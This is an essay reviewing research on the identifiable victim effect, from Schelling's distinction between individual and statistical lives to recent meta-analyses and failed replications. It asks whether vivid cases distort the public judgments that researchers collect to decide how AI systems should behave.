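# The identifiable victim effect and vividness when values are elicited through cases

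## The identifiable victim effect and the use of cases to learn what people value

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help or concern to a specific, identified person than to unidentified people. Economists were discussing it by the late 1960s, and psychologists have since looked for it mostly in charitable giving. It now also bears on how companies and researchers find out how the public wants AI systems to behave. They often ask people to judge concrete cases, which may involve a particular person.

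The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished individual lives from statistical lives in a 1968 essay on public spending, in a passage quoted at the start of Jenni and Loewenstein's *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (1997). Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would mail in large amounts of small change to save her. But if the newspapers reported that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, he predicted that few people would give money. The people who would die in the hospitals are as real as the girl, but they are known in advance only as part of a number or a probability, so they are called statistical victims.

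Schelling had a practical reason for separating the two. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes how economists of the time struggled to put a value on life-saving public projects. Schelling proposed valuing small changes in risk instead of lives. Suppose that cleaner air in a city of one million people lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points. The policy should save two lives. Schelling proposed using market prices or surveys to find out what that small reduction in risk is worth to the people who might die. The distinction was therefore part of a dispute about how to learn what people value from the start.

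A well-known example of the effect is the public response to Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987. Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein remark that similar resources spent on preventive health care for children could have saved hundreds of lives, but that fundraisers struggle to raise money for it.

### Identification, number, vividness and scale

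Rescuing a child from a well differs from funding a preventive health programme in many ways besides whether people know the victim's name. Jessica's accident had already happened, and she would probably have died without help. She was the only person at risk, so a rescue would save everyone in danger. Television also showed pictures of her and interviews with her parents. Jenni and Loewenstein pointed out that any of these differences could explain the public's response. Later researchers have tested some of them separately, and the results make sense only if we distinguish four things.

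A victim is identified once they are a particular person, even if people know nothing about them. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, wrote two versions of an appeal for a housing charity. In one, the charity had already chosen a family from a list; in the other, it was going to choose one. People gave more in the first version, and personal details could not be the reason because neither version revealed which family.

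The singularity effect is the tendency to help one identified person more than an identified group with the same need. To study it, Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, described either one sick child or eight. They gave readers no personal details, an age, an age and a name, or an age, a name and a picture. The treatment cost the same in every version and would reach all the children or none, so the share of victims a donation could save stayed constant. However, a picture in this design both identifies the child and makes the description more vivid.

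Vividness is how concrete, detailed, emotionally interesting and easy to picture a description is. It can change while the victim stays equally definite. Jenni and Loewenstein asked people about a road accident on a remote highway, describing the victim as either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of the 85 people who rated both versions, 64 rated them equally important, 13 rated the anonymous person higher and 8 rated the secretary higher. A second study, about a man or woman trapped by an earthquake, also found no reliable effect from adding a biography or a photograph. Its groups had only 35 to 41 people each, so it could have detected only a fairly large difference, and Jenni and Loewenstein accept that a more sympathetic victim might have moved people.

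Scale is how the response changes as the number of victims grows, and it can be distorted even when no victim is identified. A donor who would give $10 to save one child and $10 to save eight shows scope insensitivity, meaning that the response stays about the same whatever the number. If the donor would give only $6 to save the eight, that is compassion fade. An appeal that contrasts one photographed girl with a statistic about millions of hungry people changes identification, number, vividness and scale together, so a larger gift to the girl would not show which of them mattered.

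### How researchers measure the effect

Two measures of effect size recur in this literature, d and r. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. If people give $2.50 on average to a named child and $2.30 to an unnamed one, and the standard deviation is $2, then d is 0.10. The measure r is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. When the two groups are the same size, a d of 0.10 is about the same as an r of .05. This is a small effect. If gifts were normally distributed, a random donor to the named child would give more than a random donor to the unnamed one about 53 times in 100.

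Studies also differ in how many options each respondent sees. In separate evaluation, each respondent sees and rates only one option. In joint evaluation, each respondent sees the options side by side and rates or funds all of them. *Choice-justifications after allocating resources in helping dilemmas*, for example, concerns a case of joint evaluation where people must divide resources between a project with a named and pictured victim and a similar project without one. Someone who sees only the vivid version does not know that a plain version exists, so they may not think to discount the vivid details, even if they believe those details should not count.

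### Learning values from cases

Case-based elicitation means learning what people value by collecting their judgments about specific situations instead of asking them to endorse general principles. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure for doing this with AI systems and illustrated it with legal advice.

The researchers began with 33 "seed" cases, questions a user might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users says the company sells user data and runs advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be. Twenty legal experts then met online in six small workshops to discuss which kinds of AI response would suit each case. They could choose a content warning, a refusal that sends the user to a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with legal facts, or a follow-up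 question. The researchers used the experts' reasons to identify the dimensions that matter. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

Next, GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote new versions of a case, changing one dimension at a time. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it for themselves, or share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate each response on five-point scales for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also edit the cases. An AI system facing a new question could then draw on the judged cases much as a court draws on precedent.

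This procedure does not control how vividly a case portrays a person at risk. The experts name dimensions that matter in law, and the language model varies the chosen one but also rewords the rest of the case. The game company, for example, is "popular" in the first version, "successful" in the second and "prominent" in the third. That is harmless for a game company, but in a case about an injured child, such rewording could add or remove the details that make a reader care. Feng and colleagues also expect cases on which people take no firm stance to make weak precedents, and a repository built on that advice might favour cases that stir people. They did not test for either problem.

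Asking people to endorse principles avoids showing them a vivid victim, but principles are vaguer than cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three could endorse the principle that an AI system should be helpful yet want different things from it, and their judgements of a particular answer would reveal the difference. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that cases in which principles conflict let people teach a model which principle matters more. Feng and colleagues propose using cases to complement principles, not replace them. Their model is what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases in light of each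 other.

AI companies already use cases to learn what people value. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. From these rankings, OpenAI inferred where participants disagreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and it used some of the disagreements to revise the document. It did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later analyzed participants' reasons, using data from the same study. Participants had rated criteria for a good response to each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Such reasons make a ranking easier to audit, but they will not show that a vivid detail influenced participants who did not notice its effect on them.

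OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, and that participants judged behaviour in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. The design also limits what the feedback can show about vividness. Participants compared responses side by side, but they did not compare a vivid description of a situation with a plain one, so their evaluation of any victim was separate rather than joint.

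### What counts as a distortion

A distortion is a change in a verdict caused by a feature that the respondent, on reflection, would not want to count. A gap between verdicts on a named and an unnamed victim is therefore not necessarily a distortion, because the respondent might stand by it. The test here is the respondent's own reflection, but writers on the effect also appeal to consistency between two descriptions of the same facts, and to moral standards that hold whatever the respondent thinks.

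Consistency is the easiest of these to test. A treatment with a 90% survival rate has a 10% mortality rate, so a person who accepts it under one description and refuses it under the other has made a mistake in at least one of the two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stable answers across equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference. Inconsistency can have large consequences. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from data used to train AI models, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But inconsistency does not show which of the two answers to keep. The test also applies only when the facts are the same, and an identified victim often differs from a statistical one in how certain the harm is and how many of those at risk a rescue would save.

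Jenni and Loewenstein tried to find out what people prefer on reflection by comparing two ways of asking. Some people rated scenarios scattered through a questionnaire, while others saw the matched scenarios side by side, which made the difference between them obvious. Among the 86 raters, 26 gave more importance to preventing ten certain deaths than to preventing ten expected but uncertain ones, and 6 did the reverse. Among those who saw the scenarios side by side, 11 favoured preventing the certain deaths and 8 the uncertain ones. This suggests that people do not endorse the preference once they notice it, although the difference between the two conditions was only marginally significant. In contrast, direct comparison did show a preference for saving a larger share of the endangered group. Of 41 people who compared the scenarios directly, 21 preferred saving 25 out of 25 people to saving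 25 out of 50,000, and only 3 preferred the reverse.

So people stood by their preference for saving a large share of a group, but Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that it should guide policy, because the size of the group often depends on how the group is described. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. People therefore endorse the preference on reflection even though it can make their choices inconsistent, and experiments can't settle whether reflection or consistency should take priority.

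Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that teaching people about the discrepancy between giving to identified and statistical victims lowered their gifts to identified victims without raising their gifts to statistical ones. If reflection has this effect, the reflective verdict is not obviously the better one. Loewenstein and Small describe sympathy as caring but irrational, and deliberation as rational but uncaring.

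An outside moral standard could settle the matter, but people disagree about which one to use. One standard is that every life counts equally. By that standard, Paul Slovic's *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) can be read as placing the failure in how people respond to large numbers, because people who make great efforts for one victim become numb to those who are "one of many". The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Jenni and Loewenstein cite, holds instead that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved.

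The main positions in the debate use these standards differently. Those who think that vivid cases distort judgment appeal mostly to consistency and reflection. Those who think the effect is too small or unstable to matter need no standard, since vividness cannot badly distort a verdict it hardly changes. Those who think identified people have a stronger moral claim appeal to an outside standard and deny that the named and statistical cases are morally the same. Those who welcome concrete cases as a cure for indifference to numbers also appeal to an outside standard, usually the equal worth of lives, but they think the verdict on the plain case is the one that needs correcting.

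Suppose a company asks the public whether a medical chatbot should answer questions about drug doses. In one case, a named seven-year-old is hospitalized because of a wrong answer. Another case states that answering would raise the risk of the same injury by one in 500,000 for each of a million users, or two expected injuries in total. If respondents want the chatbot to refuse in the first case and answer in the second, the company needs to know whether the vivid case led them to give the harm more weight than they would want to.

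## The view that a named victim draws more weight than reflection supports

On one view, respondents who want the chatbot to refuse only in the seven-year-old's case are reacting to how the harm is presented. A single concrete child arouses a feeling that a number does not, and the feeling leads respondents to give the harm extra weight that they would not want to count if they noticed it. Support for this view comes mainly from experiments on charitable giving.

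### Identification without information

A name or photograph identifies a victim, but it can also suggest the person's sex or background, and some donors may feel more sympathy for people with that trait. If they give more, researchers can't tell whether they are responding to the trait or to the victim being a particular person. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen when donors decided how much to give.

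In their laboratory study, students at Carnegie Mellon University each started with $10 in tokens and drew a number. Half then drew a card that made them lose their tokens. Each student who kept the tokens could share them with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number just before deciding how much to give, and the rest just afterwards. Everyone stayed anonymous, so givers learned nothing about the loser from the number. The 39 who drew first gave $3.42 on average, while the 37 who drew afterwards gave $2.12, a d of about 0.6. Nearly the same share of each group gave nothing, so the difference came from the size of the gifts. Of those who drew first, 46% gave away at least half of their money, compared with 19% of the others.

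In the field study, 234 people at an airport, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh earned $5 for answering an unrelated survey and then read a letter from the housing charity, Habitat for Humanity. Both versions of the letter described the same four families and promised a house to the one in greatest need. People gave $2.93 on average when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it said the charity had yet to choose, an effect size (d) of about 0.26. About 70% gave something in the first case and 57% in the second. Small and Loewenstein also gave 42 students one version each to check whether the wording affected trust in the charity. The two groups thought the money about equally likely to build a home and the family about equally needy.

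This is the cleanest test of identification because little else differs between the letters. A family does not become needier when a charity picks it. Jenni and Loewenstein had traced the effect mainly to the share of an endangered group that a rescue would save, but that share was the same in both letters. The result supports those who see the effect as a distortion, because it is hard to think of a reason a donor could give for the extra 60 cents. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, since the difference in the field study only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

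### One child and eight children

Kogut and Ritov used richer descriptions, closer to those in a vivid case. In their first study, 247 students at the Hebrew University said how much they would give towards a drug costing 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000 at the time). When the drug would save one child, the average offer was 47 shekels if the students knew nothing about the child and 84 if they knew the child's age and name and saw a picture. When it would save eight children, the averages were 44 and 43. Identification therefore raised the average offer for one child but not for the group of eight.

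In the intermediate conditions, the average was 26 shekels when participants knew only the child's age and 73 when they knew the age and name. Neither differed reliably from the 47 shekels for the unidentified child; only the version with the picture did. Because the picture also adds vividness, this study can't isolate the effect of identification as the Habitat letters can.

In a second study, Kogut and Ritov asked 112 students to rate on a seven-point scale how "worried, upset and sad" the story made them. The average was 5.3 for one identified child, 4.0 for one unidentified child and 4.4 for eight children, identified or not. Students who reported more distress also offered more money (r = .30), and when Kogut and Ritov adjusted for distress, the advantage of the single identified child shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly differed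 between the groups and did not predict the offers.

These students rated their distress after saying how much they would give, so a generous offer might have led them to report more distress. A third study reversed the order and used real money. The 78 students earned ten shekels, rated their feelings and then decided how much to donate. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight identified children, and the single child again caused more distress. The study had no unidentified victims, so it supports the singularity effect but does not test the effect of identification.

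The finding about distress supports the case for distortion if donors give partly to relieve their own distress, because the size of the gift then reflects how upset they are as well as how much they think the child's life matters. But Kogut and Ritov leave open whether donors were distressed for the child or for themselves. They also warn that their victims were attractive young children from the students' own society, and they expect identification to have no effect for victims who do not arouse such emotions.

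### Teaching people about the effect

Small and colleagues asked what happens when people think harder about their gifts. In four studies at or near a university in Pennsylvania, people earned $5 for a survey about technology, then read an appeal from Save the Children and could put any of the money in an envelope. One appeal showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that the money would go to her. The other gave figures, such as the more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed immediate food aid. The average gifts in three of the studies were:

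| Study | Before or alongside the appeal | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson (121 people) | Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Combined appeal (159 people) | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| | Statistics added to Rokia's story | $1.43 | – |
| Priming (165 people) | Calculation questions | $1.19 | $1.54 |
| | Feeling questions | $2.34 | $1.45 |

The one-paragraph lesson contrasted the money that Americans sent for Jessica McClure with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who would die in car accidents in the coming year. It did not advise readers how much to give. People who read it gave Rokia less than half as much as people who did not, while both groups gave about the same amount to statistical victims. Readers could have corrected for the weak reaction to statistics by giving more to the hungry millions, but on average they did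 not, so the lesson made giving consistent almost entirely by lowering the larger gift.

Readers may have been trying to please the researchers. The lesson said people react "more strongly" to specific victims, and a reader could take "more" to mean "too much". So Small and colleagues gave a further 99 people the lesson in one of two wordings, either that people react more strongly to specific victims or that they react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts in the four groups ranged from $1.00 to $1.43, with no significant differences, so the wording probably did not cause the drop. But everyone in this study had read some version of the lesson, and each group had only about 25 people, so readers may still have been guessing at what the researchers wanted.

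That worry applies less to the combined appeal, which did not mention any bias. Rokia needed the money as much as before and would still receive it, yet adding figures about other hungry people cut the average gift by 40%. Perhaps the figures made a few dollars seem too little to matter. Small and colleagues designed the priming study to avoid this explanation. Before reading an appeal, some people solved problems such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Those who did the calculations gave Rokia about half as much as those who wrote about feelings, while gifts to statistical victims hardly differed. The study had no unprimed group, but people who read Rokia's story alone in the other studies gave $2.38 and $2.83 on average, so the arithmetic probably lowered gifts more than the feeling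 questions raised them.

These results are the best argument for the view. Average gifts to statistical victims stayed between $1.14 and $1.54 in the three studies, whatever people had read or done beforehand. Gifts to Rokia ranged from $1.19 to $2.83, and fell to about the same level as gifts to statistical victims when people learned about the effect, saw the statistics or did some arithmetic. If stability is a sign of a genuine preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues hold, the statistical appeal came closer to measuring one than the appeal for Rokia did.

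But gifts to the hungry millions may have held steady because donors never felt much about them. Small said in an interview (Stanford GSB, 2007) that statistics easily override people's feelings, whereas it is hard to create feelings towards statistics. If so, we can't infer from the steady gifts that donors had thought the matter through.

### Why one person might arouse more feeling

Kogut and Ritov's explanation starts from research on how people form impressions. People expect a single person to be a coherent whole, so they take in more about one person than about a group and reach firmer judgements. They are also more likely to imagine the situation from one identified person's point of view, which distresses them. Eight children have no single point of view to adopt, even with names and a photograph. The distress comes quickly, and donors can decide what to give because of it before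 they have worked out how much good the gift would do.

Deliberation can weaken the influence of a feeling, but it does much less when there was little feeling to begin with, as with statistics about three million hungry children in Malawi. Small and colleagues therefore predicted that analytic thinking would lower gifts to an identified victim and leave gifts to statistical victims unchanged, and their results matched the prediction.

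Feelings may also shape how people deliberate. Loewenstein and Small, in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, argue that people who pity a victim are good at finding reasons why the victim deserves help, while people who feel nothing look for an excuse not to give. They suggest that allegations of misconduct at United Way, a large American charity, hurt its donations so badly because donors had never felt much about the charity and the scandal gave them a pretext to stop giving. If they are right, asking respondents to justify a verdict on a vivid case would not filter out their sympathy, because that sympathy would have influenced which reasons they found.

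The evidence that feeling causes the effect is mixed. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, linked the value people put on lives to their reported feelings and bodily responses, and found signs that compassion may start to decline with the second endangered life. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, manipulated people's moods. People in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, but people in a good mood showed no such preference. This result also bears on whether people would endorse the effect, since few would want the weight they give to a child's injury to depend on their mood.

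Other measurements fit the account poorly. In the lesson study, people's reported feelings did not differ significantly among the four groups, even though one group gave more than twice as much as the others. Feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (r = .55, compared with .33 to .39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Forty-two students each read one version of the Habitat letter, and those who read that the charity had already chosen the family did not report significantly more sympathy or responsibility for the family than the others did. Small and Loewenstein reply that people feel less when no real money is at stake. In an unpublished study that used their laboratory game, they found more sympathy for losers whose numbers the students had already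 drawn.

### From gifts to verdicts

None of these experiments asked anyone to judge how a person or an AI system should behave. To get from the gifts to a claim about case-based elicitation, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. People give more to one identified victim than to statistical victims.
2. They do so because one concrete person arouses stronger feeling.
3. On reflection, they would not want the added feeling to count.
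4. A feeling that raises gifts also changes verdicts about conduct.
5. The cases used to learn people's values arouse that feeling, much as charity appeals do.

If all five are true, verdicts on vivid cases give salient harms more weight than respondents would want.

The experiments test the claim about gifts directly, although later replications of the work by Small and colleagues and by Kogut and Ritov did not find the effect. The distress ratings and the priming study also give some support to the claim about feeling.

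The lesson study supports the claim about reflection less than it might seem to. People were free to ignore the lesson, so the fall in gifts to Rokia is some evidence that they did not stand by the larger amount. But nobody showed them both amounts and asked which they would choose on reflection. The priming study is weaker evidence still, because working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds may put people in a calculating frame of mind without making them reflect on whether a hungry child should receive their money.

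Small and colleagues reject the usual form of this premise. They hold that there is no correct amount to give, so the effect shows only that people care inconsistently, not that they give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. They describe the consequences of deliberation as bad for social welfare, because total giving fell. They also don't think deliberation always makes people less generous, and cite an experiment in which people decided which AIDS patients should receive subsidized drugs. When a second task kept them too busy to think carefully, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness. With time to think, conservatives still did so, but liberals helped both kinds of patient equally. Reflection can therefore raise the weight people give a harm as well as lower it, so a company could not assume that the verdict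 giving a harm less weight is the considered one.

The experiments do not test whether the effect carries over from gifts to judgments about conduct. A gift to Rokia costs the donor up to $5, and the donor may refuse without wronging anyone, whereas a respondent who judges the chatbot gives up nothing but reaches a verdict that affects other people on both sides. If the chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses, a parent who needs to know a safe dose may not find out. A respondent moved by the seven-year-old may forget that parent, which would make the distortion worse than it is in charity. But because the question is about a rule for everybody, the respondent may think of the parent straight away, and then sympathy would matter less. We can't tell from experiments on gifts which is more likely.

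Some findings suggest that identification affects more than generosity. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein found that people punish identified wrongdoers more severely than equivalent unidentified ones. Kogut and Ritov cite a 1990 study by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky, in which physicians were more likely to order an extra test when considering one patient than when considering a group of similar patients. Both studies concern judgements about how to treat people, so they are closer to the chatbot question than donation studies are, although participants in neither were asked for a general rule.

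The cleanest evidence comes from a charity appeal for Habitat for Humanity, where a real family either had or had not been chosen. An invented elicitation case about a chatbot has no real victim in either version, and a name only makes the child easier to picture. The experiments that isolate identification may therefore have little to do with invented cases. The contrast between Rokia and the statistics looks more like the contrast between a vivid case and a plain one, but it changes identification, number and vividness all at once. Kogut and Ritov's first two studies found an effect with hypothetical gifts, so the victim may not have to be real, but their students read about a child in a medical centre who needed money soon.

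Respondents also tend to judge several cases in a row, as OpenAI's participants did. Kogut and Ritov suggest that Jenni and Loewenstein found no effect of vividness because each respondent considered several victims, and so may have reacted to each as people react to members of a group. If they are right, a named victim might carry less extra weight in a study with several cases than in an appeal that people read once, but nobody has tested this in the experiments on giving.

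Even sound verdicts can produce a bad rule if the cases are unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, argue that courts often make bad rules this way. A court that has just studied one case in detail can easily recall it, and may therefore assume that future cases will resemble it. This is the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Having to decide the case narrows the court's attention further. The cases that reach higher courts are also unusual, because litigation is expensive and most ordinary disputes settle.

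Schauer and Zeckhauser's example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over an advertisement by civil rights leaders. The advertisement's factual errors were mostly trivial and few copies of the newspaper circulated in the state, but the jury awarded $500,000. The Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for any public official to win a libel suit, including one whom a newspaper has falsely accused of financial wrongdoing. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that the rule may be a good one, but they think the Court would almost certainly have written a different rule if it had started from a typical case.

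Four years earlier, Schauer had argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that even ordinary cases can have this effect, because a judge has to focus on the facts at hand. These arguments rest on legal examples and general psychology, not on experiments with judges. They concern how common a harm seems rather than how much sympathy it arouses. Even if respondents gave the seven-year-old's injury the weight they would want to, the company could still write too strict a rule because it overestimated how often such injuries happen. A representative sample of cases would help with that problem, but it would not stop the named child from arousing more sympathy than the two expected injuries.

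## The view that the effect is too small or unstable to matter

If people don't give a named child extra weight, it doesn't matter whether they would endorse doing so. Early experiments suggested that people give a named child considerable extra weight, but larger studies have mostly found little or none. Some researchers conclude that the effect barely exists. Others think it exists but varies so much with the victim and the wording that the average effect is a poor predictor of the effect in any one case.

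### The average across studies

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons, from 13 articles, of help for identified and unidentified victims. The studies measured help as money people gave, or as money or time they said they would give. The average effect was r = .05, with a 95% confidence interval from .003 to .10, so it was only just distinguishable from zero.

That effect has a d of about 0.10, so a person shown the identified victim gives more than someone shown the statistic only about 53% of the time. The d of about 0.6 in Small and Loewenstein's laboratory game corresponds to about 66%. An experimenter would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10, but the Habitat for Humanity experiment had 234 people in all.

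Lee and Feeley looked at 15 characteristics that might explain why results differed between studies, and only the number of identified victims clearly did. The average effect was r = .10 when a single person was identified and r = −.09 when a group was, so identifying a group reduced help if anything. This fits Kogut and Ritov's claim that identification increases help only for individuals.

Lee and Feeley also report that the effect seemed reliable under narrower conditions, when an appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. This list is uncertain because the data do not show that photographs make a difference. The average effect was .07 in studies with a photograph, which differed significantly from zero, and .01 in studies without one, which did not. But the difference between the two averages was not significant (p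 = .47).

Another comparison is more relevant to the chatbot example, which sets one named child against a number. The average effect was .13 when the unidentified victim was also a single person, and .01 when the unidentified victims were a group. The difference fell just short of significance, and some of the comparisons with groups probably had a group on the identified side too, which would lower their average. Still, these results give little sign that people reliably respond more to one identified victim than to a number.

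When a study had several identified versions, Lee and Feeley used the one with the most personal detail, which would tend to raise the estimate. But their average of .05 also includes conditions that researchers had designed to weaken or eliminate the effect, which would tend to lower the estimate. For example, Small and colleagues taught half of their donors about the effect, and those donors' gifts entered the meta-analysis as a separate comparison.

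### Allowing for unpublished results

If journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, a meta-analysis of published studies will overstate the effect, a problem known as publication bias. Lee and Feeley checked for it by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on the low side suggests that null results are missing. They saw no serious gap. However, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, point out that the three studies best able to detect an effect found almost none. One had 12,802 participants and an r of .004.

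Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), using robust Bayesian meta-analysis. The method starts from a set of rival models instead of assuming that the published results are a fair sample. The models differ in whether the true average effect is zero and whether the true effect varies from study to study. In some, every result was equally likely to be published, while in others significant results were more likely to be published, or small studies exaggerate the effect.

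Each model predicts a different pattern in the data. For instance, if journals favoured significant results, there should be many results just past the threshold for significance and few just short of it. A model that assumes this bias corrects its estimate by giving more weight to the kinds of results that seem to be missing. The method then scores each model by how well it predicted the actual results and averages the models' estimates, weighted by score.

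Models with no effect contribute an estimate of zero, and they predicted the data well, which pulled the average towards zero. The data were about 15 times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one, so a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up about 94% confident that there is none. The averaged estimate was r = .002, with an interval from 0 to .004. At that size, a person shown an identified victim would give more than a person who wasn't about 50.1% of the time.

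This result is less decisive than it looks. The evidence of publication bias was only moderate. The 15 to 1 figure also depends on the effect sizes built into the rival models, and it would have been lower against a model that predicted only a tiny effect.

Maier and colleagues also replicated the experiments by Small and colleagues using hypothetical gifts, including the lesson about the effect and the appeal that added statistics to Rokia's story. Whether the victim was identified explained essentially none of the variation in gifts. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3%, which corresponds to a d of about 0.11. The replication therefore rules out an effect close to the original size, but it can't quite rule out the small average effect that Lee and Feeley found.

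### Large new experiments

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's study, which had asked 112 Israeli students about one sick child or eight. In 2019 they recruited 2,003 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 1,835 who met criteria set in advance. Participants read that a new drug could save either one child or eight if $500,000 was raised soon. Some read nothing more about the children, and others saw names, ages and a picture. Two further versions also gave the children's nationality, American or Russian. Participants then imagined they had just earned $5 and said how many whole dollars they would give.

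Participants offered about the same for one child as for eight. Offers were also nearly equal for unidentified children, identified children and identified American children, with differences below d = 0.06. Russian children were the exception, as participants offered less for them than for unidentified children (d = 0.19) and reported less distress (d = 0.21). Identification therefore lowered both offers and distress when it revealed that the child was foreign.

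Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, argued that the comparison between Rokia and the statistics was unfair. Rokia's appeal included a photograph, told a story, concerned a child and explained how the money would help her. The statistical appeal was a bulleted list with no photograph, covered adults as well as children, and did not explain how the money would help.

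In one study, researchers gave 1,085 Americans the same story in two versions, one about a girl named Rokia and one about girls across Kenya. The text came with a photograph of a girl, a map or no picture. The researchers used photographs of three different girls so that no single face could determine the result. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. Neither the text nor the picture significantly affected these amounts, people's feelings, their willingness to volunteer or their support for government aid.

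Hart and colleagues had already found much the same in a study of 924 people, who read about poor single mothers in the United States or Kenya. Responses were similar whether people read about one named mother, five named mothers, statistics about millions of mothers, or the statistics together with one named mother. But people reported stronger feelings, and more willingness to volunteer and to support public aid, when the mothers were American.

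These studies are unusually relevant to case-based elicitation because respondents judged government aid policy and didn't just decide what to do with their own money. But the matched wording limits what the Rokia study can show about vivid cases. It shows that respondents gave no more weight to one girl in a story than to many girls in the same story. A company that compares a story about an injured child with a bare probability of injury is making something closer to the original, unmatched comparison. The features that Hart and colleagues removed as confounds are part of what makes a case vivid. The photograph is an exception, since they tested it separately and found no effect.

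In a field experiment that Lesner and Rasmussen published in 2014, people received fundraising letters that featured either an identifiable victim or statistics about victims. Hart and colleagues report that the two letters drew similar responses. This matters because the recipients were deciding whether to send real money to a charity rather than answering a survey.

Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, also used real donations. Their paper was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the hypotheses and methods before data collection. Journals normally commit to publishing such studies whatever the results, which removes one source of publication bias. In two experiments with a reported total of 3,671 people, each participant chose either 60 pence for themselves and 10 for a poor child, or 50 pence each.

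In the first experiment, the researchers either had already picked the child at random from a group or would do so after the decision. As in Small and Loewenstein's work, participants learned nothing about who the child was. In the second, participants either saw the child's name, age, gender, nationality and photograph or did not. Some participants in each experiment saw all the payments. The rest saw only their own payments and had to click to find out what the child would receive. The table gives the share who chose the generous option:

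| Experiment | Child | All payments shown | Child's payment hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Already chosen | 93% | 65% |
| | Not yet chosen | 92% | 56% or 59% |
| Second | Identified | 91% | 64% |
| | Not identified | 93% | 66% |

(The paper gives two figures for one of the groups.)

Identification made no significant difference when people saw all the payments. Vu and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because 92% of these people already chose the generous option and identification could hardly raise that share. A ceiling effect does not explain the results for people who had to click to see all the payments, since far fewer of them were generous. In the first experiment, there was a hint that identification made this group more generous, although the difference fell just short of significance in an exploratory analysis. There was no such hint in the second experiment, where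 the child had a name and a face. If vivid details caused the effect, it should have been larger in the second experiment.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people, in which identifying victims changed how people felt but not how much they donated. Västfjäll had earlier co-written *Compassion Fade*, so this null result did not come from a researcher hostile to the field. The result weakens the argument that a named victim distorts verdicts, because that argument depends on the added feeling changing what people decide. Donors did give more if they rated their feelings before donating instead of afterwards.

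In a broader review of research on charitable giving, published in July 2026, the sociologist René Bekkers and colleagues also found that the identifiable victim effect had failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report. The effects of asking people for money directly and of matching their gifts did replicate. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of publications in the field are replications, and that about 60% of those agree with the original study. The failed replications are probably some of the same studies described above, so the review adds little independent evidence about this effect.

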